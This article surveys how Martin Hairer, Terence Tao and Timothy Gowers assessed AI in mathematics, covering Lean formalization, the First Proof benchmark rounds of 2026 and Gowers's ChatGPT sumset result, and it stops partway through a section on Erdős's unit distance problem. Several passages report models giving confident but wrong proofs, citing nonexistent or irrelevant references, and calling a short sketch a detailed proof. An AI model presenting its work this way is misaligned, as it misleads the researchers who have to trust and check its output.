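# Martin Hairer, Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers on AI in mathematics

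## What each had said and built by the end of 2024

Martin Hairer, Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers are mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal and spoken publicly about what computers can and cannot do in mathematics. Gowers, who won in 1998 and works at Cambridge and the Collège de France, connected functional analysis (the study of infinite-dimensional spaces) with combinatorics (the study of finite arrangements). Tao, who won in 2006 and works at the University of California, Los Angeles, has written on prime numbers, differential equations and many other subjects. Hairer, who won in 2014 and works in Lausanne and London, studies equations with random noise. His theory of regularity structures makes sense of such equations when their solutions are too rough for ordinary calculus.

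"AI in mathematics" covers several kinds of software that work differently. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It can write a proof, but the text reads fluently whether or not the argument is correct. Automated theorem proving is much older and means having a computer find a proof by itself, by any method. Classically, a program starts from statements in a formal language and applies rules of logic until it reaches the goal or runs out of time. With a proof assistant, a person or another program has to supply the proof as code, and the assistant checks every step.

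Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant use Lean, which comes with Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can call on. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language is called formalization. It is slower than it sounds because even facts that nobody justifies on paper, such as the continuity of polynomials, must already have been proved in Lean, and the user must find them. Where a step is missing, the user types "sorry", and Lean flags the gap and checks everything around it. Lean certifies the statement exactly as typed, so people still have to check that it is the one they meant. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard (2022) made the case for these tools to pure mathematicians in *What is the point of computers?*, arguing that computers might soon help to prove theorems in areas where they had been of no use before.

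### Gowers and human-style proving

Gowers came to the question first, in a 2000 essay, "Rough Structure and Classification", which set out three stages. Computers were then doing the boring calculations. Soon, databases of concepts and proof methods would make them a real help in finding proofs, though no threat to anyone. Within a century they would be better than humans at proving theorems. Gowers illustrated the second stage with an imaginary conversation in which a mathematician asks a computer whether every dense enough set of whole numbers contains three evenly spaced members, a, a + d and a + 2d. The computer says yes, because d can be 0. After the mathematician rules that out, it starts suggesting methods. Gowers (2017) shortened the timescale in *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, where he expected computers to overtake humans at finding proofs within "a small number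 of decades".

Gowers had been working on the puzzle named in the title of that talk. A hard problem leads to smaller problems, which lead to more, so a program that searches widely at each level soon has more possibilities than it can ever try. People somehow keep the search tiny. Gowers and Mohan Ganesalingam, then a research fellow at Trinity College, Cambridge, wrote a prover that was meant to do nothing a good human mathematician would not do. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, banned backtracking altogether, which limited the program to what they called routine problems, the ones a good mathematician solves without having to undo a wrong step.

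The program keeps a list of hypotheses and a list of targets still to prove. It also has a fixed list of move types in order of priority, and it repeatedly applies the first one it can. Deleting used-up statements and tidying have the highest priority, followed by reasoning forwards from the hypotheses and then backwards from the target. "Suspension", near the bottom, means treating an unknown object as if it had already been found and working out what properties it needs.

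One of their examples is to show that a closed subset A of a complete metric space X is complete. (In a complete space every Cauchy sequence, a sequence whose terms crowd together, has a limit.) The program expands the target into the statement that every Cauchy sequence in A converges in A, then picks an arbitrary one. X is complete, so the sequence converges, and the program names its limit a. Its small library contains the fact that closed sets contain their limits, so a lies in A. The program then expands the remaining target, which is to find a point of A that the sequence approaches, and tries a, which completes the proof. Each type of move has sentence templates, and a second pass merges neighbouring sentences that repeat each other. Because the moves follow human steps, the output reads like a textbook proof.

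To test the write-ups, the pair asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to prove the same five problems, and in March 2013 Gowers put all fifteen proofs on his blog. Readers commented and gave marks for clarity and style, without knowing that a program had written a third of the proofs. Nobody voiced a suspicion, although readers preferred the human versions for most of the problems. Gowers then revealed the program's involvement in a second post and asked readers to identify its proofs. Each problem drew at least 300 votes. Typically about half the voters chose correctly, and slightly under half of those said they were certain. Many readers had noticed that the program's proofs kept ending with "we are done", which made them easier to identify.

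That result is about style, since existing provers could already solve every one of the problems, as Ganesalingam and Gowers said themselves. They also could not tell how many of the voters were mathematicians. They hoped that human methods would carry a program further in the long run, but the record so far favored brute search. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP had searched for eight days and settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question that had been open for six decades. Ganesalingam and Gowers replied that the Robbins proof is a string of rather arbitrary steps, with nothing along the way to show that one is getting closer, so only a huge search could find it. Most proofs that mathematicians find, they said, have a main difficulty and an idea that gets around it.

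They supported this with a small exercise, which is to show that if a subset S of a group contains $xy^{-1}$ whenever it contains x and y, then it contains the inverse of each of its elements. A program from the 1970s by Raymond Reiter took an element b and looked for x and y in S with $xy^{-1} = b^{-1}$. It went through the conditions in the order they were written, tried x = y = b, and got the false equation $bb^{-1} = b^{-1}$, which it rejected after testing it against a small group. A person would have started with the hardest condition, and would also see immediately that the equation makes b the identity. The detour takes a fast machine almost no time. But someone who relies on that speed never learns the trick that would have avoided the detour, and on harder problems such tricks keep the search small.

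I think a fair reader could still doubt whether the tricks can all be written down.

Their own program ran into this difficulty on an easy problem, showing that the intersection of two subgroups is a subgroup. Nothing in the program prevented it from making true but pointless deductions about inverses, so its developers had to plan new restrictions.

Gowers returned to the idea in April 2022, when he reported in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* a grant from the Astera Institute for a small Cambridge group of up to about three PhD students and two postdocs, for about three years in the first instance. According to the project's site, *Human-Oriented Automatic Theorem Proving*, the group would use "traditional programming methods" and hoped that some of the work would later feed into machine learning. The choice fits his interests, because a trained network may find a proof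 without anyone learning how, and he and Ganesalingam had described themselves as "fascinated by the question of how people manage to think of proofs". In *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, he called the field's progress disappointing, with many problems that an averagely good undergraduate can do still far beyond the best programs. His long-term goal, according to G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers* (2023), was to enable computers to replicate what mathematicians do.

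Zhangir Azerbayev (2022) objected the same day in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*. He asked whether the human method of finding proofs might be "illegible", meaning that nobody could write it out as rules a person can follow. Playing Go at a human level certainly seems to need such a method, and Azerbayev expected the possibilities in Go to be far simpler than those in mathematics. He allowed that he might have this backwards, and that proofs might have a structure so simple that a program could search them without learning.

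By the end of 2024, the stronger evidence favored machine learning. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which had learned by trial and error to write proofs in Lean, and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. Gowers, one of the two people who marked the answers, said that one construction went well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art.

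### Tao and proofs in pieces

Gowers also started the kind of open online collaboration that Tao later combined with Lean. In January 2009 he proposed posting a research problem online and letting "anybody who had anything whatsoever to say about the problem" join in. Tao took part in the resulting Polymath Project from early on, according to Quanta Magazine. A weakness of such projects is that someone trustworthy has to check everything strangers send in, but a proof assistant such as Lean does most of that checking.

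Tao tried the combination on a theorem that he and Gowers had just proved with Ben Green and Freddie Manners, in *On a conjecture of Marton* (2023). Mathematicians know it as the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem. Take strings of n bits and add them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0; the set of all such strings is $\mathbb{F}_2^n$. For a set A of strings, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members. If A is a subspace, which here means a non-empty set that already contains all those sums, then A + A is no bigger than A. The theorem deals with sets that come close to this:

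> If $|A+A| \le K|A|$, then there is a subspace V, no larger than A, such that at most $2K^{12}$ shifted copies of V cover A.

For K = 2 that gives at most 8,192 copies, however long the strings are. Earlier bounds grew faster than any fixed power of K, and getting down to a power was the whole difficulty. The exact power matters less, and Liao (2024), in *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in $\mathbb{F}_2^n$*, soon brought 12 down to 9 with a few simple refinements. The proof trades sets for random variables and works with a kind of distance between them,

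$$d[X;Y] = H[X'+Y'] - \tfrac12 H[X] - \tfrac12 H[Y],$$

where X′ and Y′ are independent copies of X and Y, and H is entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a random variable is. The distance is zero when X and Y are both uniformly spread over the same subspace.

Tao began leading the formalization in Lean within days of the paper, and it took about three weeks, ending in early December 2023. The work ran on a "blueprint", a version of the proof in mathematical prose, cut into small definitions and lemmas. Each piece has a link to its Lean counterpart and a list of the pieces it depends on. Software turns those lists into a coloured graph that shows which pieces are finished and which are ready to start. A volunteer can pick a lemma once everything it depends on has been stated, and prove it without following the rest of the argument. Lean rejects a proof with a gap, so nobody has to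 trust the volunteer.

In September 2024 Tao started a much larger project, the Equational Theories Project. It concerns sets with one operation, x∘y, and no other assumed structure. A law is an identity that holds for all elements, such as x∘y = y∘x. The goal was to determine, for each ordered pair of the 4,694 simplest laws, which use the operation at most four times, whether the first law implies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 questions, about 22 million. Each needs either a derivation showing that the implication holds or a counterexample, a system that obeys the first law but breaks the second. For example, the game of rock, paper, scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative one. If x∘y is the winner between x and y, the order of the players makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. But it is not associative, because (rock∘paper)∘scissors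 is scissors, while rock∘(paper∘scissors) is rock.

Computers can check thousands of small tables like that, and this brute-force search refuted most of the false implications. Automated provers found derivations for many of the true ones. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so a modest number of proofs settled a great many pairs. People concentrated on the remaining cases, where they had to invent new constructions. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) combines human and automated proofs, all checked in Lean, with the last checks completed in 2025. The automation mostly used these older methods. Language models helped with minor tasks such as completing code, and contributed little to the mathematics.

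Tao nevertheless expected a lot from language models. In a 2023 essay for Microsoft, he predicted that the AI of 2026, if used properly, would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research. When writing Lean, he used GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code, and found it handy for short routine steps. In September 2024 he tried OpenAI's new o1 model, which reasoned at length before answering. With plenty of hints, it could correctly solve a hard problem in complex analysis, but it did not come up with the key ideas and made some real mistakes. Tao compared working with it to advising a weak, though not hopeless, graduate student. He considered earlier models closer to hopeless, and thought one or two more rounds of improvement might bring the models to the level of a competent student.

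### Hairer's test problem

Hairer is the hardest of the three to place before 2025. The clearest evidence is one exchange from late November 2023, when Tao's volunteers were still at work on Freiman–Ruzsa, and it concerns formalization. Buzzard was visiting Lausanne, and Hairer wanted to see how Lean worked in practice. Buzzard (2023), in *Hairer challenge*, passed the resulting problem on to Lean's online forum: for any dimension d and any degree N, find a smooth function ρ on d-dimensional space, equal to zero outside the unit ball, such that

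$$\int \rho(x)\,P(x)\,dx = P(0)$$

for every polynomial P of degree at most N. Integrating against ρ, in other words, reads off the value of the polynomial at the origin.

Hairer had sketched several proofs on the spot. Buzzard could not turn any of them into code in real time, and did not know that part of the library well enough even to state the problem quickly. The next day Hairer joined the thread and explained that he had in mind the reconstruction theorem, the basic piece of analysis that makes regularity structures work. The theorem is modern, and its proof is short and needs little machinery, so he hoped it would not be too hard to formalize. His goal was to "figure out how easy it is to actually formalise analysis".

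The contributors settled on a linear algebra proof that Hairer had outlined. Each polynomial P gives a rule that turns a function ρ into a number, the integral of ρP. If different polynomials always give different rules, then for any finite list of independent polynomials one can find a ρ that produces any chosen values, including the polynomials' own values at the origin. Different polynomials do give different rules, since otherwise some non-zero polynomial would integrate to zero against every smooth function on the ball, which is impossible. That is nearly the whole proof on paper. The Lean version took about 300 lines, and the contributors filled in the last "sorry" 3 days, 6 hours and 45 minutes after Buzzard's post.

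Much of that time went on things that a mathematician would not think of as steps. Mathlib lacked basic facts about polynomials in several variables. The same file came to contain two attempts, and Sébastien Gouëzel spent a while filling gaps in one without noticing the other. He also found that the argument he was completing failed in dimension zero, a case nobody had thought about. Hairer suggested a more natural assumption for one of the general lemmas, and the final version uses it. Mario Carneiro, another contributor, thought the library should grow until the result took no more than 50 lines.

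The proof is now in Mathlib's archive under Hairer's name. The Lean community's *Smooth functions whose integral calculates the values of polynomials* describes it as "a test of the state of the library suggested by Martin Hairer". The results were mixed. Lean could handle the analysis, but a lemma that Hairer could prove in a few lines had taken several experts three days, and the reconstruction theorem itself remained to be done. Hairer's posts in the thread are friendly and practical, and he does not mention language models in them.

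## Hairer's doubts and the test he helped to set, 2025 to October 2026

In 2025 Hairer attended the ISAAC congress, a large mathematics meeting in Astana, and the host, Nazarbayev University, interviewed him. In the interview, *Martin Hairer at ISAAC 2025*, his main objection to language models was that AI takes what is already on the internet and looks for the most plausible answer, so it "does not create new ideas". He said that someone who asks it who has worked on a famous problem gets a list of references that all look right, but one of them does not exist.

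AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, bothered Hairer for another reason. He called it very useful and "absolutely fantastic work", but said it gives no real understanding, which is what mathematicians are after. He felt the same about self-driving cars that work 99.99% of the time for reasons nobody knows. This objection would apply even if the machine were always right. Gowers had a similar concern when he chose to program human reasoning steps instead of training a network.

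In a New York Times interview of 7 February 2026, reprinted in The Star as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, Hairer again discussed whether AI can produce new ideas. A high-school student had written to him, worried that the models would soon make mathematicians useless. Hairer replied that mathematics is "quite 'safe'". Models had become good at made-up problems, he said, but he had seen no plausible example of one producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". This claim is more careful than the one he made in Astana in 2025, which he based on how the systems work. Here he reported what he had seen so far, which a single good example would be enough to change.

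In the same interview he complained that the output is hard to trust, and said his ideal was a model that one can trust. Models "display absolute confidence", and he found it laborious and "intellectually painful" to work out whether an answer was correct. It reminded him of dealing with a graduate student who might be strong or might just be good at bluffing. He had also noticed that models explain the easy steps at tedious length and then say very little at the crux. He compared this to a weak undergraduate who knows where a proof starts and ends, wanders in between, then writes "and therefore" and hopes it works.

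Hairer does not dismiss the tools, though. He and ten other mathematicians wrote *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They took it as beyond doubt that mathematicians could already make good use of commercial AI for searching the literature, checking manuscripts for errors, writing code and trying out ideas. They did not know whether such a system could solve a research question without an expert steering it.

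### How First Proof works

Most existing tests could not settle that. Many used contest problems. Others, such as FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, used hard questions whose answer is a number or a formula, so that a computer can grade them. Research questions usually call for a proof, which an expert has to read. A model with web access may also find an answer online instead of working it out.

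So ten of the eleven each contributed one question that had come up in their own research. Each already had a proof of about five pages or less that nobody had put online. The group published the questions with encrypted solutions on 5 February 2026 and released the solutions on 13 February. Anyone could try the questions in between. The group took no money from AI companies for this round and did no work for them.

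They set the page limit because the models' answers got worse beyond a certain length, and they avoided questions that need a picture because the models were bad at those. As a result, most of the ten questions are lemmas, small steps on the way to a bigger theorem. They also belong to the last stage of research, after somebody has found the right question and framework. First Proof has no way of testing that earlier work, which Abouzaid and colleagues illustrate with the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a process that describes how they change.

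### Hairer's question

Hairer's contribution is Question 1, which comes from work with Jacopo Peroni. It concerns $\Phi^4_3$, a random field on a three-dimensional box whose opposite faces are joined. This is one of the few quantum field theories with interacting particles that mathematicians can construct rigorously. Its samples are so rough that they have no values at single points, only averages over regions. Hairer asks whether adding the same smooth function ψ, not zero everywhere, to every sample produces a field equivalent to the original, meaning that the same events have probability zero for both.

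For a single random number that follows a bell curve, the answer to the same question is yes, because a shift makes some values more likely and others less likely but rules none out. For infinitely many random numbers, the answer can be no. Ten tosses will hardly distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, but in an infinite run the frequency of heads identifies the coin with certainty. Mathematicians call the probability laws of the two infinite runs mutually singular.

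The shifted and unshifted fields are mutually singular too, so the answer to Hairer's question is no. To prove it, Hairer and Peroni found a quantity that does the job of the frequency of heads. Write $u_N$ for the field with all oscillations finer than a cutoff N removed, and consider

$$\frac{1}{(\log N)^{\gamma}}\int \left(u_N^3-3c_N u_N+9c_{N,2}\,u_N\right)\psi\,dx .$$

Here $c_N$ and $c_{N,2}$ are constants that grow with N and cancel the infinities in the cube, and γ is a fixed number between ½ and 1. For the original field, the quantity tends to zero as the cutoff increases. Adding ψ to the field contributes an extra $9c_{N,2}\int\psi^2$ to the integral. This term grows at least as fast as log N, and therefore faster than the $(\log N)^\gamma$ in the denominator, so the quantity diverges.

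The answer is much easier to guess than to prove. A formal calculation comparing the "densities" of the two fields produces a divergent term, which suggests that the fields are mutually singular. Hairer and Peroni warn that this proves nothing, and give a simple example in which the distributions converge although the logarithms of their densities do not.

According to Hairer's commentary, the AI attempts failed in two ways. He had earlier posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of the argument. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted the note and wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof, even though the prompt demanded the standards of published mathematics. In other attempts, the model correctly deduced that a smooth shift gives an equivalent field, but only by assuming that $\Phi^4_3$ is equivalent to the free field, its counterpart without interaction. That equivalence holds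 in two dimensions but not in three.

Both failures closely fit his complaint in the newspaper, since the text was confident but the decisive step was missing or wrong. But this is only one question, and he judged the answers himself.

### The February results

The First Proof group put all ten questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think on 4 and 5 February. Each attempt used a single prompt, with no follow-up. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that only the answers to the ninth and tenth questions were correct. Tamara Kolda, who set the tenth question, also gives two out of ten in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. She calls the Google system Gemini Deep Research, but its name in the group's own paper is Deep Think.

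Neither success shows much originality. A nearly identical proof for the ninth question already existed, and Kolda traced the main idea of the tenth solution to an older paper that the model had not cited. But Kolda judged that solution better than the human one because it needed less computation, and planned to borrow from it. If this is recombination, as Hairer had said in Astana, a specialist can still learn from it.

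The models' answers were usually, but not always, confident. On the sixth question, about graphs, ChatGPT wrote that it could not find the answer and offered a weaker statement, which was correct. Gemini claimed to have a full proof, but its argument became vague where it needed to reach the conclusion.

The companies did better with systems that the public could not use. OpenAI ran an unreleased model that was still in training. Its chief scientist first said that six of the ten answers were probably right. In *Our First Proof submissions* (20 February 2026), OpenAI withdrew the second answer and kept five: the fourth, fifth, sixth, ninth and tenth. Hairer's question is not among them. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. The score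 of five therefore includes some human help, which the rules of First Proof did not allow.

Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia seemed to solve six of the problems, although experts disagreed about one. Google said no human had intervened. Outsiders who connected several public models to check each other for mistakes solved only one problem beyond the two solved in the authors' trials.

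Across all these attempts, AI had at least partially solved about eight of the ten problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who was not involved, pointed out that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the round had taught them how hard it can be to check the answers. Hairer had made the same point about trust, and it now applied to a whole community of readers.

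### The June and October rounds

The organisers ran everything in the second round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten new problems whose human proofs were up to eight pages long. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were university "harnesses", programs that call public models many times and have them check one another's work. ProofCouncil came from Zurich and Aarhus, Momus from Princeton, and the third from a UCLA group that included Tao. Each system had one attempt and at most 24 hours.

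Thirty specialists then graded the answers as they would papers submitted to a journal. They did not know which system had written each answer, since the editors had given the answers animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing answer. On Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry, no system made real progress.

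ProofCouncil was the best single system, but reports of its score differ. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives six, and *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives six or seven. The organisers' later figures imply seven.

The referees' reports support Hairer's description of the write-ups. Referees repeatedly found routine steps explained in meticulous detail and the hardest ones glossed over, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. The reports are better evidence than Hairer's own impression because they come from many readers who did not know whose work they were reading. Citations were also poor. Several solutions to a problem about Möbius bands followed an earlier paper by Richard Schwartz so closely that they reused its labels, and some never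 mentioned it.

In the third round, in October, the organisers allowed problems with human proofs of up to twelve pages, tested five systems, and deducted points for wrong answers, so leaving a problem blank could score better than attempting it. First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven without a harness. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Humanize, a harness built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved none.

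| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | anyone | the organisers | the organisers |
| Who judged | informal discussion | about 30 referees, blind | about 30 referees, blind |
| Best single system | about 6 (Aletheia) | 6 or 7 (ProofCouncil) | 9 (ProofCouncil) |
| OpenAI's model | about 5, with some human help | 5 | 7 |
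| Problems solved by at least one system | about 8 | 7 | 10 |

A combined score out of thirty or a trend line would be misleading, because the problems were different each time and the proofs got longer. Selection also affected the June results. Before that round, the contributors tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten that went into the test. Even ProofCouncil had changed by October, because its builders had moved it to newer models. Results also depend on who judges the proofs. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their own harness on the June problems and recorded a pass on all ten. But an AI model did most of the judging, and the group, which includes Tao, warns that this differs from validation by experts.

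The February total of eight in the bottom row of the table combines the problems solved by OpenAI's model (about five) and Google's (about six), with some solved by both. Someone who used both systems would have had two sets of confidently written proofs and would have needed to check them all to know which to believe. In June and October, the referees did that checking.

Hairer appears to have had no part in the later rounds, although the referees were anonymous and he could have been one of them. The June report has four authors, Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, and he did not contribute a problem. The October announcement lists the same four as contacts. The project began to accept unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not use them to pay its editors. Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), still describes it as an independent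 assessment.

### What is left of the doubts

The October scores count most against the idea that models are unreliable on well-posed research problems with fairly short proofs. In February the best public models solved two such problems. By October GPT-6 Astra could usually solve one with a single query, and all ten queries cost $36. ProofCouncil did better but cost $1,888.

Trust has improved less than the scores suggest. GPT-6 Astra submitted an answer to every problem in October, although wrong answers were penalized. Three of its ten proofs were wrong, and a reader had to find out which. Anthropic's system, Siege, submitted nothing for some problems, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). If it did so because its confidence was low, that is closer to what Hairer had asked for. The bad references he had described in Astana also remained a problem. Referees found the citations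 adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

The evidence on new ideas, mostly from June, is mixed. One system solved a problem about an equation with random noise, which is Hairer's subject. Its proof differed from the human one and impressed the referees. The three mathematicians who set the problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it. If a new argument counts as a new idea, this result is hard to reconcile with the flat statement that AI creates no new ideas.

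The outcome of a June problem in probability is more ambiguous. Take independent coin tosses that each give 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and form a weighted average of the results. The problem is to find the values of p for which this average is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, linked the problem to a well-known conjecture about sums of real numbers, and used a partial result on that conjecture to prove the inequality for every p up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k with any whole number k, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The referees judged the work novel. Its main tool was a special case of the same conjecture, but ProofCouncil did not identify this link, which Milojević and Sudakov considered the most important part of their own proof.

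Williams also observed that the problems nobody solved in June tended to be further from the existing literature, roughly as one would expect if Hairer is partly right.

His remark about AlphaFold is harder to test with a score, but Abouzaid's February question, about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces, gives some idea of what it meant. The AI proofs had errors that an expert could repair with a lot of computation, which would become extremely burdensome in any more general setting. Abouzaid's proof avoids most of that computation and extends readily to other spaces. A grader who marks only correctness would give his proof and a repaired AI proof the same mark.

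Hairer based his reply to the student on a claim about whether a machine can come up with a new concept. No mark in First Proof, including that one, measures this ability, and in June the organisers wrote that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment that would.

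## How Gowers and Tao revised their estimates, 2025 to July 2026

Late in 2025 Gowers wrote on Twitter that, while trying to prove a result, he had come to a statement that looked true and would help him if it was. Instead of proving it himself, he asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and about 20 seconds later he had a proof, which relied on a lemma he had not heard of. He was confident that he would have proved the statement himself in very roughly an hour. He wrote that mathematicians had entered the "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up their research but they are still needed.

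Gowers was less optimistic on his blog at around that time. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, he predicted that current approaches would reach a plateau, with models doing well on questions that a good expert finds fairly straightforward but struggling with research problems, which are almost by definition harder than that. He attributed this to the training data. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts and the reasoning that led to the key object, so it looks as if mathematicians guess an object and then check that it works. A model that learns from such papers does the same, and on a hard problem it produces an unexplained object and a plausible but wrong argument that it works.

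In the post, Gowers also reports on his human-style proving project. The Astera grant had paid for several PhD students and a couple of postdocs, and the group had won further money to build a public database of "structured motivated proofs", in which every idea has a visible origin. Contributors would enter proofs through an interface that does not let them type, so someone who needs an object x with a certain property cannot just write down a clever formula for it. They have to build x from what is already on the screen, or leave it unknown and collect the properties it needs, much as the 2013 program did with "suspension". They may use a known theorem only if it is obvious, and the rule of thumb for "obvious" is that ChatGPT suggests it early when asked without cheating.

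The project kept its aim but changed its method. In 2022 Gowers wanted to program the steps of human reasoning. Now he wanted to record them so that AI could train on them. In the prototype, a language model carried out the moves. The project aimed to collect about 1,000 proofs in two years. When Gowers (2026) demonstrated the prototype in Cambridge on 31 March, he still called it "very preliminary". Meanwhile, AI models improved before the database was ready.

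### The sumset experiment

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, posted on 8 May, Gowers (2026) reported a "fairly large revision" of his estimate of what language models can do. Papers in combinatorics often introduce a new quantity and ask more questions about it than their authors have time to think about, so some of the questions are probably not very hard. Supervisors like to give such questions to beginners. Gowers looked for problems of this type and took his from a paper by Mel Nathanson on additive number theory.

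Nathanson's questions, like the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, are about the size of a sumset A + A, but here A consists of k whole numbers. For k = 3, the set {0, 1, 2} has five different sums and {0, 1, 3} has six. The number of sums always lies between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2, and every size in between occurs for some A. Nathanson had shown that numbers below $2^k$ are enough to produce all these sizes, and asked whether smaller numbers would be enough.

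ChatGPT took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to bring the exponential bound down to a quadratic one, which is the best possible. Nathanson's proof and ChatGPT's both combine an evenly spaced set, which has few sums, with a Sidon set, which has as many as possible. Nathanson in effect used the powers of 2 as his Sidon set, while ChatGPT used one of the much more compact Sidon sets that mathematicians have long known. Gowers thought the substitution was obvious once one rewrites Nathanson's inductive proof in these terms, but he could not tell whether the model had found it that way.

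The question is harder for sums of h members instead of two, because some sizes between the smallest and the largest are impossible and the constructions are far more complicated. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out exactly which sizes occur when k is large, using sets whose numbers grow exponentially with k. Gowers asked ChatGPT to improve on this. It first reduced the bound on these numbers to an exponential in k raised to a power just above ½, and then, when he "got greedy", to a polynomial in k for each fixed h.

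| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| First improvement of Rajagopal's bound | 16 min 41 s |
| Writing it up as a preprint | 47 min 39 s |
| Outline of a polynomial bound | 13 min 33 s |
| Checking the doubtful technical statements | 9 min 12 s |
| Writing up the polynomial bound | 31 min 40 s |

The computing took just under two hours. Gowers said that his own mathematical input was zero and that even his prompts were not clever. He did not check this part himself, because he would have had to read Rajagopal's paper closely first. He sent the first preprint to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal. Rajagopal later said the polynomial version was almost certainly correct.

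Rajagopal also explained the new idea, in a guest section of the post. His own construction used geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, …, and what makes them useful is that their sums coincide in a few predictable ways. Four copies of one term add up to the next term, for instance, so if 0 is also in the set, 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 and 16 + 0 + 0 + 0 are the same four-term sum. Each number in the series is tied to the next, which forces the numbers to grow exponentially. ChatGPT cut the chain into separate links. It took numbers $u_1, \dots, u_r$ with no coincidences at all among their short sums, and added four times each of them:

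$$G=\{0,\;u_1,\dots,u_r,\;4u_1,\dots,4u_r\}.$$

Four-term sums in G coincide only when $u_i+u_i+u_i+u_i = 4u_i+0+0+0$. This gives about half as many coincidences as a geometric series of the same length, which is still enough for the proof. The $u_i$ need not be large, since constructions going back to 1938 supply suitable numbers of polynomial size. Rajagopal's final bound for the whole construction is of order $k^{10h^3}$. The true answer is at least of order $k^h$, but nobody knows where it lies between the two.

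Rajagopal called the first improvement a routine modification of his work. He found the second "quite ingenious", an idea he would be very proud to have had after a week or two of pondering, and as far as he could tell it was completely original. Most of the remaining proof follows his own closely. He is only one reader, and he was an undergraduate researcher when he did the original work, but few people could have known better what was missing from it. His verdict is awkward for Hairer, who had said in February that he had seen no plausible example of a genuinely new idea from a model. Hairer could reply that the ingredients were old and only their use here was new, but Gowers had already remarked that a lot of perfectly good human mathematics combines existing knowledge.

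### What is left for a beginner

Gowers judged that the result would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis in combinatorics. Supervisors used to start doctoral students on a gentle open problem, he reasoned, but a model may now solve such a problem in an afternoon. He concluded that the minimum standard for a contribution has risen from proving something new that somebody finds interesting to proving something that a language model cannot.

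He qualified this by noting that students can use the models too, so the bar is to prove something with a model that the model cannot prove alone. In his own collaborations of this kind, the models had made useful contributions but had not produced game-changing ideas. He did not know how far his experience applied to other fields. Combinatorialists usually start from a question and work backwards, while people in other fields may start with a group of related ideas and see where it leads. That takes a sense of what is interesting, and he could not tell how good the models would be at it.

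He was blunter about credit. A human author could certainly have published the result, but he saw no point in sending it to a journal, since nobody needed credit for it except Rajagopal, whose framework it used. He suggested a separate repository for AI-produced results, where each proof would come with a mathematician's certification or, preferably, a formal version. He also imagined a mathematician solving a major problem in a long exchange with a model, giving useful guidance while the model had the main ideas and did the technical work. He did not think people would call this a major achievement by the mathematician.

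Like Hairer, Gowers gets letters from people who wonder whether mathematics still makes sense as a career. His answer was less reassuring than Hairer's. He said the days of having one's name forever attached to a theorem may be nearly over for everyone, and that people who want that kind of immortality should know this. He still saw a great deal of value in struggling with problems, partly because people who have solved hard problems themselves will probably be better at solving them with AI, just as good programmers get more out of coding tools.

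### The unit distance problem

Less than two weeks later came a result that nobody could call gentle. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance in the grid. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², every point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by that factor turns the distance into one unit. With distances that arise in more and more ways as the grid grows, he reached

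$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

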